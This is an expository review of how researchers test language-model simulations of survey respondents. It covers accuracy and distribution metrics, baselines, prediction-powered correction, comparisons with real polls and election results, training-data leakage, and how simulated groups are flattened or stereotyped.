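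Which simulation method looks better can depend on whether the correlation is calculated across each person's choices or across people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 Americans play five games with real money and compared their choices with simulated ones. Across each person's five games, simulations based on a two-hour interview had an average correlation of 0.48 with the real choices, below the 0.56 for simulations based only on demographics. Across people within each game, the interview-based simulations did better, with 0.11 against 0.04. The higher figures mostly reflect predicting which games lead people to give larger amounts. The lower figures measure how well the simulations predict which people are more generous, and neither method did this well.

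### How consistent people are with themselves

Many studies ask people the same questions again after about two weeks and divide by how well they match their own first answers:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the simulation ÷ test-retest agreement

Park and colleagues had participants answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers the second time. Simulations that used both their interviews and their other survey answers matched 72.8% of their answers. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a score of 0.92 relative to the participants' own consistency.

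Dividing by the participants' own consistency also raises the score of a simulation that knows nothing about the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample matched 59.3% of answers, which becomes a score of 0.75 when divided by 79.5. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency the simulation closes. Here it closes (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or about two thirds. That is a substantial improvement on guessing, but the simulation's score of 0.92 makes the match look nearly complete.

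Test-retest agreement is also not a strict ceiling on a simulation's accuracy. Suppose a man has an 80% chance, on any given day, of saying he supports the death penalty. His answers on two different days will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always answers "support" will match him 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68). The score exceeds 1 only because his answers vary from day to day and the simulation's don't.

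If people remember their first answers, they will repeat them more often than they would based on their opinions alone. Park and colleagues found some sign of this. For 108 of 131 questions, people's agreement with their own answers from two weeks earlier was higher than reliability estimates from earlier rounds of the General Social Survey, where the interviews were two years apart.

Correlations can be adjusted similarly with Spearman's correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, that of the people and that of the simulation. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real answers. People's answers correlated at 0.76 with their own later answers, and the simulation was almost perfectly consistent between runs. Dividing 0.64 by the square root of 0.76, then adjusting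 slightly for the simulation's reliability, gives about 0.74. The corrected correlation estimates how well the simulation tracks people's stable opinions, but the correction doesn't make any individual prediction more accurate.

### Whether the group has the right shape

A researcher studying a population may not care who gave which answer, and may not be able to match answers to people. She can instead compare the real and simulated answers as groups, most simply by comparing their means. Peng and colleagues divide the difference in means by the standard deviation of the real answers so that they can combine questions with different scales. If real answers average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 and simulated answers average 4.6, the difference is 0.4 standard deviations.

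A correct mean can still hide a large error. Suppose that half of a group answers 1 and the other half answers 7, and a simulation answers 4 for everyone. The mean is perfect, but the simulation has turned a bitterly divided group into a group of moderates, and nobody in the real group gave the answer that it assigns to all of them. Three other measures detect this:

- **Ratio of standard deviations.** This is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated people differ from one another less than the real people do.
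- **Total variation distance.** For each possible answer, take the difference between its real and simulated shares, ignoring the sign. Add these differences and halve the total. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.
- **Wasserstein distance**, or earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average number of steps by which answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

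The table applies them to four simulations of the divided group. All four have the correct mean.

| Simulated answers | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people | Ratio of standard deviations | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 0.50 | none | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 for people who said 1, 6 for people who said 7 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Half 1 and half 7, assigned at random | about 0.50 | about 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
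| 7 for people who said 1, 1 for people who said 7 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Total variation does not account for how far apart the answers are, so it is equally bad for the first two simulations even though the second is much closer to the truth. Wasserstein distance accounts for this, so it suits ordered scales, while total variation suits options that have no order. The last simulation matches the group's overall answers exactly but gets every person wrong. Some studies instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. Park and colleagues avoided it because it is undefined when a simulation never gives an answer that some real people give, which was common in their simulations based on demographics.

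Even when a study compares each simulated person with the real one, reporting only the average error can hide errors at the ends of the scale. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would, then checked accuracy separately for people with low, middling and high scores. The models were most accurate for people in the middle. For people at the extremes, they often gave answers close to the middle of the scale, or did well at one end and badly at the other. Because most people are near the middle on most traits, the average error was lower than it would have been for very shy or very outgoing people alone.

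A simulation can also match the distribution of answers to every question and still get the relationships between questions wrong. Suppose that half of a population supports the death penalty and half supports longer prison sentences. In reality, 30% support both, 30% support neither, and 40% support just one, so the correlation is 0.2. If the simulated people instead split into two equal camps, one supporting both and the other supporting neither, each policy still has 50% support, but the correlation is 1. Researchers who want to study how opinions are related therefore have to compare correlations between questions as well.

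### What a score has to beat

Since a guess can score 0.62 or more, a fidelity score means little without baselines. The lowest baseline is random answers. The next is the same model answering without being told whom to simulate, and any improvement over random answers comes from its general knowledge of how people answer. The third is the model given only demographics, such as age, sex, income and party, and any further improvement comes from knowledge about groups. Only a digital twin's improvement over this third baseline can be attributed to knowledge of the individual.

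These steps can be very small. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, average accuracy was 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for the model without a persona, 0.746 for the model with demographics alone, and 0.748 for twins given over 500 of each person's earlier answers. The correlation across people rose more clearly. Reporting only the last accuracy figure would greatly overstate how much the personal data improved accuracy.

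A model without a persona may still show a small positive correlation across people if participants saw different versions of a question. Suppose that some rated a cheap product and others rated an expensive one. If the model and the participants both tend to rate the cheap product higher, their answers will correlate even though the model has no information about any individual. Correlations should therefore be compared with this no-persona baseline too.

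Di Cursi and colleagues also drew answers at random from the known distribution of scores in the general population. This is a harder test than uniform guessing because the random answers are distributed like real ones. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with a conventional statistical model that learned from other participants' answers to the same question. With 200 such answers per question, it matched 69.8% of the survey answers, about the same as the simulations based on interviews. A researcher who already has 200 answers per question could therefore do about as well without the language model. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) generalizes this comparison with a measure called the equivalent sample size, which is the amount of human data an ordinary algorithm would have to train on to predict as well as the language model.

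For experiments that compare people under two conditions, researchers usually check whether the simulation reproduces the direction, statistical significance or size of the difference. Hullman and colleagues report that in the largest such comparison, which covered 156 studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model that produces effects in nearly every experiment will reproduce most of the real ones, so the test has to include experiments in which people showed no significant effect.

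### What a past match permits

Suppose a simulation beats all of these baselines on fifty survey questions, and a researcher then wants to use it on a new question without surveying people. Hullman and colleagues call this practice "validate-then-simulate" and object to it for two reasons.

One reason is leakage, since a model may have done well on the old questions because it had seen their answers in training. The other reason, which applies even without leakage, is that small errors can badly distort a result if they are related to what the researcher is studying.

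A simulation can predict most individuals correctly and still misstate the difference between groups. Suppose a town has equal numbers of women and men, and 52% of the women and 48% of the men support a new road. A simulation gives the right answer for 96% of individuals, but its mistakes all make women more favourable and men less so. It therefore reports 56% support among women and 44% among men. Overall support is still exactly 50%, but the difference between women and men has tripled, from 4 points to 12. A larger simulated sample would repeat the same errors and make a researcher more confident in the wrong number. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which predicted labels that were 90% accurate led to an estimate that was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

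A safer way to generalise about accuracy is for the researcher to list all the questions she might want to ask, put a random sample of them to people, and compare their answers with the simulation's. Because the sample is random, the simulation's average error on it is a fair estimate of its average error on the whole list, with a margin of error she can calculate. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether support is nearer 20% or 80%. But it does not show that the errors are unrelated to sex, income or anything else she might want to study, and it does not apply to questions outside the list.

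A past match does justify using simulations for exploration. In the approach that Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate", a researcher tries out many versions of an experiment on simulated people, then runs the most promising ones with real participants. If the simulation was wrong, the human study can reveal the error, and the main loss is wasted effort. That loss may still be considerable, because many effects in social science are small, and a slight bias in the model can create or reverse a small effect. In one set of simulated experiments that they describe, the model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

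### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A researcher can get a trustworthy estimate from simulated answers if she also collects some human ones. She surveys a random sample of people, simulates the same people, and measures the simulation's average error. She then subtracts that error from the estimate given by a much larger set of simulated answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces this method to older survey sampling methods that combined a human sample with a statistical model's predictions. The best-known modern version of the method is prediction-powered inference.

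Suppose a researcher wants to know a country's average support for a policy on a scale from 1 to 7. She simulates 10,000 people, and their average is 5.2. She also asks 200 real people, who average 4.6, while simulations of the same 200 average 5.1. The simulations of those 200 people were 0.5 too high on average, so she corrects her estimate for the country to 5.2 − 0.5, or 4.7.

The same calculation can start from the human answers:

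corrected estimate = 4.6 + weight × (5.2 − 5.1)

With a weight of 1, the estimate is again 4.7. The simulated versions of her 200 participants are slightly less supportive than the simulated country, which suggests that her sample happens to be slightly less supportive too, and the formula adjusts for that. The method does not need an unbiased simulation, because if the simulation were 2 points too high for everyone, both simulated averages would rise equally and the estimate would not change.

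But the adjustment only adds noise unless the simulation predicts which people are more supportive. Suppose that simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.2 across people and are equally spread out. With a weight of 1, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is then about 62% larger than if she had ignored the simulation. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that avoiding this requires the variance of the predictions to be less than twice their covariance with the real answers, which means a correlation above 0.5 when both are equally spread out. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that chooses the weight from the data, so that with large samples the result is never less precise than using the human answers alone. Here the best weight is about 0.2, and the estimate becomes 4.62.

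Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for how much the simulation helps when the weight is right:

variance = (variance of real answers ÷ n) × (1 − r² × N ÷ (n + N))

Here n is the number of real people, N is the number of simulated ones and r is the correlation across people. With n = 200, N = 10,000 and r = 0.2, r² is 0.04 and the last bracket is about 0.96, so the variance falls by only about 4%. If the real answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error falls from 0.106 to 0.104. The researcher could have gained the same precision by asking 8 more people.

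More simulated people would barely help, since even an infinite number would leave the reduction at 4%. A higher correlation would help much more. The reduction approaches 25% at a correlation of 0.5, and halving the number of human answers needed takes a correlation of about 0.7. Chen and colleagues point out that this is a fundamental limit on how much such predictions can contribute to estimating an average, so a better formula can't avoid it when real and simulated answers have a straight-line relationship. The high correlations across questions that some studies report are irrelevant here, because the formula depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between people.

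Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions would have been. Another study, with 100 human responses, gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to estimate the error reliably still needs the simulation. Most small surveys probably don't need it, but it may be useful where each human answer is expensive and a little extra precision matters, as in some health research.

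The correction also leaves the individual simulations mostly unchanged. When Zhang and Ma used a sample of human answers to correct each question's average error in simulated personality tests, the differences in average scores largely disappeared, but the correlations across people hardly changed. The researcher in the example has a better estimate for the country, but still can't tell from the simulation which of two citizens supports the policy more.

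All of these methods also require real answers from the population in question, collected from either a random sample or one in which each person's chance of selection is known. Some newer methods can reweight an unrepresentative sample, but they need a correct model of either how people came to be in it or how they would have answered. Researchers have no such sample for the people of England in 1900. If they used 200 surviving letters, mostly by clergymen, to correct the answers of simulated labourers, the calculation would still run, but it would move the labourers' answers towards those of the clergy.

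## Comparisons with surveys of living groups

Researchers most often test a simulated sample by comparing it with a poll of living people. The first results were encouraging, but they concerned an unusually easy question.

Argyle and colleagues tested their backstories on participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, by having GPT-3 predict each person's vote for president. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, the simulated votes had tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones across three elections. This measure treats each vote as the outcome of an underlying leaning and estimates how closely the real and simulated leanings are related. If votes divide evenly between two candidates, correlations in this range mean that about 86 to 89% of the simulated votes match the real ones. But the backstories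 stated each person's party and ideology, and simply assuming that Democrats vote for Democrats and Republicans for Republicans would also have predicted most people's votes.

Two later papers found problems that a test on votes can miss. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The match was especially poor for older adults, Mormons and widowed people, according to *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026). Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate social and political groups as participants in the 2016 and 2020 election surveys would. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), the average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated people differed too little from one another, and their opinions did not relate to their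 demographics as real people's do. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

### Tests across many questions and groups

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, to test 45 models. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles and moral dilemmas. For each question, the model must predict what share of people gave each answer. A score of 100 means the predicted shares equal the real ones, and 0 means the prediction is no better than giving every answer an equal share.

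The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Developers have since released several generations of models, which may well do better because scores rose steadily with model size, though each further gain required multiplying the size again. Letting models reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

Scores depended heavily on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on a set of American opinion questions but −38 on a set of moral dilemmas. The five best models all scored below 0 at predicting people's ratings of jokes and their answers to a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant makes it worse at simulating people who aren't well-behaved.

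Predictions also became less accurate when the prompt specified a group. On the same questions, the average score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 5.0 points for political groups, but only 1.2 points for men and women. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so these drops are probably close to the worst case.

Researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to create 554,940 simulated participants in an American survey about the arts. The simulated participants liked more things than real ones did. Their differences in taste by gender and race were exaggerated, and their differences by social class were out of date. A model trained on several decades of text may mix up what was true at different times, and if so, simulations of the past would have the same problem.

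Ordinary statistical methods often do better than these simulations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table correctly predicted 59% of individual answers, and the best model equalled it. On 16 questions about values, asked in 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%.

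*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used an even simpler baseline, which assigned every group the average answer of the whole survey. Three leading models, given persona prompts for groups in ten American and Canadian surveys, were less accurate than this baseline. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Persona prompts may not improve on a model's default answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from Americans in the World Values Survey. Adding a persona did not clearly improve the overall match and often made it worse. The match hardly changed on most questions, but it changed a great deal for a few questions and some small groups.

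In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins of its own survey participants. It gave a model each person's earlier answers as well as their demographic profile, then had the twins complete new questionnaires. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also report that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

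These errors weaken one of the main arguments for simulated samples, that they could represent people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Shor and colleagues tested this with 18 models and 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed over 17,000 Americans. The models relied mostly on a person's party, and they did much worse on uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans, whom pollsters have the most reason to simulate because they can find so few.

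### The order of facts in a prompt

Shor and colleagues also changed the order in which the prompt listed facts about each person, keeping the facts and the wording the same. For example, a prompt might mention that someone is a Republican before or after saying that she is sixty and lives in Ohio. Reordering the facts sometimes changed the estimated national support for a policy by ten points or more.

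People's answers to a survey question can also depend on the question asked before it, so pollsters vary the order. But a person's opinion of a policy does not depend on the order in which a researcher writes down facts about her, such as her party and state.

A researcher could try many orders and average the results, which would give a stable but not necessarily correct estimate. Keeping only the order that best matches an existing poll would be worse, because the match would be partly a result of that selection. It would therefore be little evidence of how well the same prompt would do on a new question.

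### Memory and prediction

A model may also match a survey well because of leakage, where a test answer, or later knowledge, reaches the model through its training data. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Donald Trump's approval rating. A model can learn the national figure from news reports without learning why any particular voter approves of him.

Removing the test survey from the training text would not solve this, because other polls asked the same question and journalists quoted their results. Hu and colleagues argue that they largely avoided the problem by asking models for the share of people giving each answer. That seems optimistic for opinion surveys, since published reports consist mostly of such shares. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey because they were fairly sure every model had training text from that year. This makes the comparison between models fairer,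 but it also makes it harder to tell whether the models inferred the answers or remembered them.

A language model can legitimately use memorized polls to estimate Trump's approval rating, but if it does, a match with survey results is poor evidence that the simulation will work on a question nobody has polled.

Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people, has tested this in a series of reports. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), the most ambitious of the earlier reports, tried to build the best possible simulated poll. The researchers drew 1,000 people from census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. They asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions.

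The simulated poll was off by 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. A real poll of 1,000 people would be off by nearly as much through chance alone. But the average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the American strikes on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model's training data ended.

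Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could questions whose answers depend mostly on party. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers to the two questions on which the simulation did best. Those questions were also easy because pollsters ask them constantly, and the results do not separate the two effects.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the model treated reports of national opinion as instructions for how each person should answer. Asking the model to reason about each person before answering reduced the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, although longer reasoning had made little difference in SimBench. The researchers told the model to begin this reasoning with party and ideology, and told it how often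 people answer "don't know" to different kinds of question, so some of the improvement may have come from what the researchers already knew about polls.

### Forecasting an election

To avoid leakage, Verasight used a simulation to forecast 14 competitive Senate races before the November 2026 election, as it describes in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. For each state, it created 1,000 simulated people, matching the mix to the 2024 election results and current figures for party support. It asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 how likely each person was to vote for each candidate, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election.

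| | Simulated polls | Averages of real polls, same date |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses. Both methods overestimated the Republicans. After subtracting each method's average lean, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the simulated polls and 5.1 for the real ones, so roughly half of the real polls' advantage came from their smaller lean. Some of the shared lean may reflect voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks. The simulated polls may have leaned further because Verasight built their populations around 2024, a good year for Republicans.

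The simulation did slightly worse than the polls, but fourteen races are too few to measure the difference precisely, especially since a national swing can affect all of them at once. The returns were also still preliminary. The model could not have memorized the results of these races, but the 2024 results were built into the simulated population, and the model may have seen earlier polls of the same races. Comparing the simulation with a simple forecast that adds a national swing to each state's 2024 result would show how much the language model contributed.

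Verasight has a commercial interest in this result, since its customers might otherwise buy simulated surveys. Pew also depends on surveying real people, though it does not sell a competing product. But Verasight recorded its forecasts in advance, so it could not later adjust them to fail, and it had already reported that its simulation did well on Trump's approval. University researchers with no surveys to sell have found similar weaknesses. Verasight's commercial interest is less a reason to doubt its reported numbers than a reason to look for a stronger simulation that it did not try.

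### Whether simulated groups differ too much or too little

Verasight also compared its simulated voters with real voters in a CNN poll. Differences between groups usually had the right direction in the simulation but were too small, whereas they were too large among Pew's twins.

Other studies also disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that the differences between simulated groups were two to four times as large as the real ones, while Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that they were about a fifth as large. Wang, Shan and Ku tested 11 models on a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity, giving each model a person's demographic profile and eight earlier answers. In the Pew survey, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents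 to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

| Test | Simulated differences between groups | Information in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Too large | Demographics and earlier answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Two to four times too large | Demographics |
| Verasight, Senate races | Too small | Profile of a simulated voter |
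| Morris and colleagues | Too small between parties | Demographics and estimated political views |
| Wang and colleagues | About a fifth of the real size | Demographics and eight earlier answers |
| Ratto | Too large or too small, depending on topic | Demographics |

The amount of personal information does not explain the disagreement. Pew supplied demographics and earlier answers, as did Wang and colleagues, but they got opposite results. When Wang and colleagues removed the earlier answers, their models reproduced about as many of the real differences as before.

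How well models reproduce group differences depends on the kind of question, but not consistently. Wang and colleagues found that the typical model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes, such as what the government should do. This is probably because savings depend closely on income and age, while people of the same income and age hold many different opinions. Yet Ratto found that models erased group differences in some circumstances, including access to services, and exaggerated others by education, sex and race. Models don't always exaggerate political differences either, since Verasight's simulated voters were not more divided than real ones.

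How the model gives its answer probably explains more. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy. If it must choose one answer for each person and always picks the more likely one, every simulated Republican will support the policy and every simulated Democrat will oppose it. The difference between the parties grows from 20 points to 100. If the model instead gives probabilities and the researcher averages them, the difference stays at 20 points.

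Verasight's reports fit this explanation. In the company's first test, described in Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, models chose a single answer for each person. According to Futurism, the simulation greatly exaggerated Black adults' disapproval of Trump. Later Verasight tests asked for probabilities, and differences between groups became too small. But the company changed the model and the profiles at the same time. It also estimated each person's party, ideology and past vote separately, which may have produced too many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. A model would reasonably give such people moderate answers, making the parties look more alike than they are.

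Asking for probabilities did not always remove the exaggeration. When Chen and colleagues tried both methods, asking for probabilities brought the overall spread of answers much closer to the real one, but group membership still predicted answers too well.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Chen and colleagues calculated both the size of the differences between groups and how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. On gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among real people and over 60% among simulated ones. But this share can rise even when the difference between groups shrinks, if answers within each group become much more alike. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 3.8 and 4.2, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5. Group membership then explains about 2% of the variation.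 If a simulation halves the difference, with averages of 3.9 and 4.1, but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.1, group membership explains 50%.

Small samples also push this measure up. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from thousands of people per question, but the simulated ones from about 100. With 100 answers, five groups that do not differ would still explain about 4% of the variation by chance. On the General Social Survey, the simulated figures exceeded the human ones by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Chance could account for much of that excess, but not for a rise from 10% to over 60%.

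The results also depend on which groups are compared. Wang and colleagues looked only at pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points. Chen and colleagues also counted cases in which real groups barely differed but simulated ones differed by 25 points or more, which made up as many as 41% of the comparisons in the survey of values. If simulated differences were unrelated to real ones, they would tend to be too small where real groups disagree and too large where real groups agree. Selecting pairs this way doesn't fully explain the small simulated differences that Wang and colleagues found, because a conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers recovered 74% of the size of the real differences in one survey and 55% in the other on the same pairs.

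The findings therefore conflict less than they appear to. Forcing a model to choose one answer can exaggerate differences, and some measures make simulated groups look too distinct even when the differences between them are too small. The remaining discrepancies seem to vary from model to model. Ratto found that different models could misrepresent the same group in opposite ways on the same question. *Population Fidelity* describes earlier work by Boelaert and colleagues (2025) in which the groups that models favoured varied arbitrarily with the model and topic.

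A researcher therefore can't correct a simulation by stretching or shrinking every difference between groups by the same amount. Some simulated differences also point the wrong way, so stretching them would increase the error. In the Pew survey that Wang and colleagues used, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in simulations by seven of the 11 models, atheists were more likely to say so.

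### Reasons, behaviour and questions nobody has asked

A model may reproduce the size of a real difference between groups by relying on the demographic profile in the prompt rather than on a person's earlier answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the model one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic profile. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income stated in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by the actual incomes of the people who had given the earlier answers.

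The model relied on the income label and used almost nothing about income from the person's own answers. With the correct profiles, this would have passed as a success in an ordinary comparison. Swapping profiles shows which part of the prompt an answer depends on, but survey answers alone cannot show whether the simulation reproduces the person's reasons.

Surveys also mostly record what people say they do. The Senate forecasts are an exception because Verasight could compare them with actual votes, but voting is unusually close to the question pollsters ask about it. In SimBench, models predicted people's choices in gambles and moral dilemmas less accurately than their stated opinions, and many of those choices were hypothetical. When Park and colleagues had people play games with real money, the simulations barely predicted which players were more generous.

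Simulating answers to a question that no survey has asked is harder still. In Verasight's first test, most simulated people took the side that was less popular among real people on whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, and almost none said "don't know". Verasight could find the mistake only by asking real people.

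## Studies of how simulated groups are flattened and stereotyped

Comparisons with fixed-choice surveys can show that a simulated group gives the wrong answers, but they reveal little about whether its members sound like real people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared free-text answers to test whether a model speaking as a member of a group resembles actual members or outsiders imagining what members would say.

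The study covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. For each one, 100 people with that identity answered questions as themselves, and 100 people without it answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. Four models from 2023 then wrote 100 answers to each question for each identity: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, and a version of Vicuna tuned without examples of refusing or moralising. The prompt was a single line, such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America."

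One question was what it is like to be such a person in America today. In others, participants gave their views on political topics such as immigration and gun regulation, or judged whether a message was offensive.

### Insiders and outsiders

Before comparing the answers, Wang and colleagues deleted phrases like "as a woman", which would have made answers look alike for trivial reasons. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each model answer was from the nearest insider's answer and from the nearest outsider's. They also used five other measures, based on shared words, average distances between embeddings, and ratings of each answer on a five-point scale.

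On the question about life in America, each identity had 24 comparisons, from six measures applied to four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, this happened in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear in the task of judging messages, where identity made little difference to what anyone wrote.

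For example, when GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border and that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A sighted person might well imagine that impaired vision shapes someone's opinion of immigration in this way.

The 24 comparisons reuse the same answers, so they are not independent evidence. Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One researcher read part of the data and judged that chatbots had written 8 of the 100 outsiders' answers about being a woman, but none of the women's own. Even a few such answers could distort the nearest-answer measure, because text written by one model is often closest to text written by another. Measures that average over all the answers are much less vulnerable to this, and for White people nearly every measure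 agreed.

### Lost variety

Wang and colleagues also measured how much answers varied within each group. They counted unusual words and phrases, calculated the average distance between embeddings and their total variance, and checked how many points of the five-point scale appeared in 100 answers. Real people's answers varied more than the models' on nearly every measure, for nearly every identity and model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. When models wrote as non-binary people, they often described others ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they".

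Part of this loss may come from the prompt. Every simulated woman started from the same line of text, while the 100 real women differed in age, region and politics. Whatever the cause, a simulation that reproduces only the average woman is easy to mistake for a good one. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reviewed 52 papers that used simulated answers and found that 35 checked nothing beyond the average answer to each question.

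Simulated answers can also vary too much when the model is asked in a different way. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models against 15 Pew surveys, mostly by asking each model to divide 1,000 imaginary members of a group among the possible answers. The simulated answers were slightly more spread out than the real ones. As in the survey tests, the answer format probably matters, because a model asked for a distribution can hedge by giving every option a share.

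Real groups' opinions were close to the sum of the influences of their two identities, but the models in this test lost this combined effect. If a model is wrong about Black Americans in one way and about Republicans in another, it should make both mistakes when it simulates Black Republicans, provided it uses both identities. Instead, the models' errors for a pair of identities looked more like their errors for just one of them than like both combined in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the model Rennard and Xypolopoulos studied most closely, the figure was 78%. Because of random noise, it would have been about 40% if the model had combined identities perfectly and 84% if it had always ignored one.

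When the models dropped one of a simulated person's identities, they were barely better than chance at keeping the one that mattered more to real opinions. They dropped race and religion too often, although these affected real answers most. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic or Jewish, while it kept "White" more often than the real data justified. A simulated Black Republican may therefore answer simply as a Republican.

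Shor and colleagues found that models do much worse on such uncommon combinations. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the same at first, but surveys include few people with rare combinations, so the survey figures for those people are unreliable. Once they corrected for this, the models did no worse on rare combinations than on common ones.

### Identity as an essence

Wang and colleagues also object to identity prompts in principle. Anyone who tells a model to answer as "a Black woman" presumes that this identity explains her answer. They argue that using such prompts routinely encourages people to see group differences as innate and fixed, a view philosophers call essentialism. GPT-4 opened some answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and some as a White man with "Hey buddy".

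Some researchers use identity prompts only to collect a wide range of ideas, so Wang and colleagues tested whether such prompts need to name a race or gender. They asked GPT-4 and the other models to do tasks such as listing the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. Demographic prompts never gave the widest range of answers. Short random biographies usually did, partly because the models repeated details from them, and star signs also worked well for one model. A star sign carries no real information about a person's opinions, so a prompt can evidently make answers more varied without making them more faithful to real people's views.

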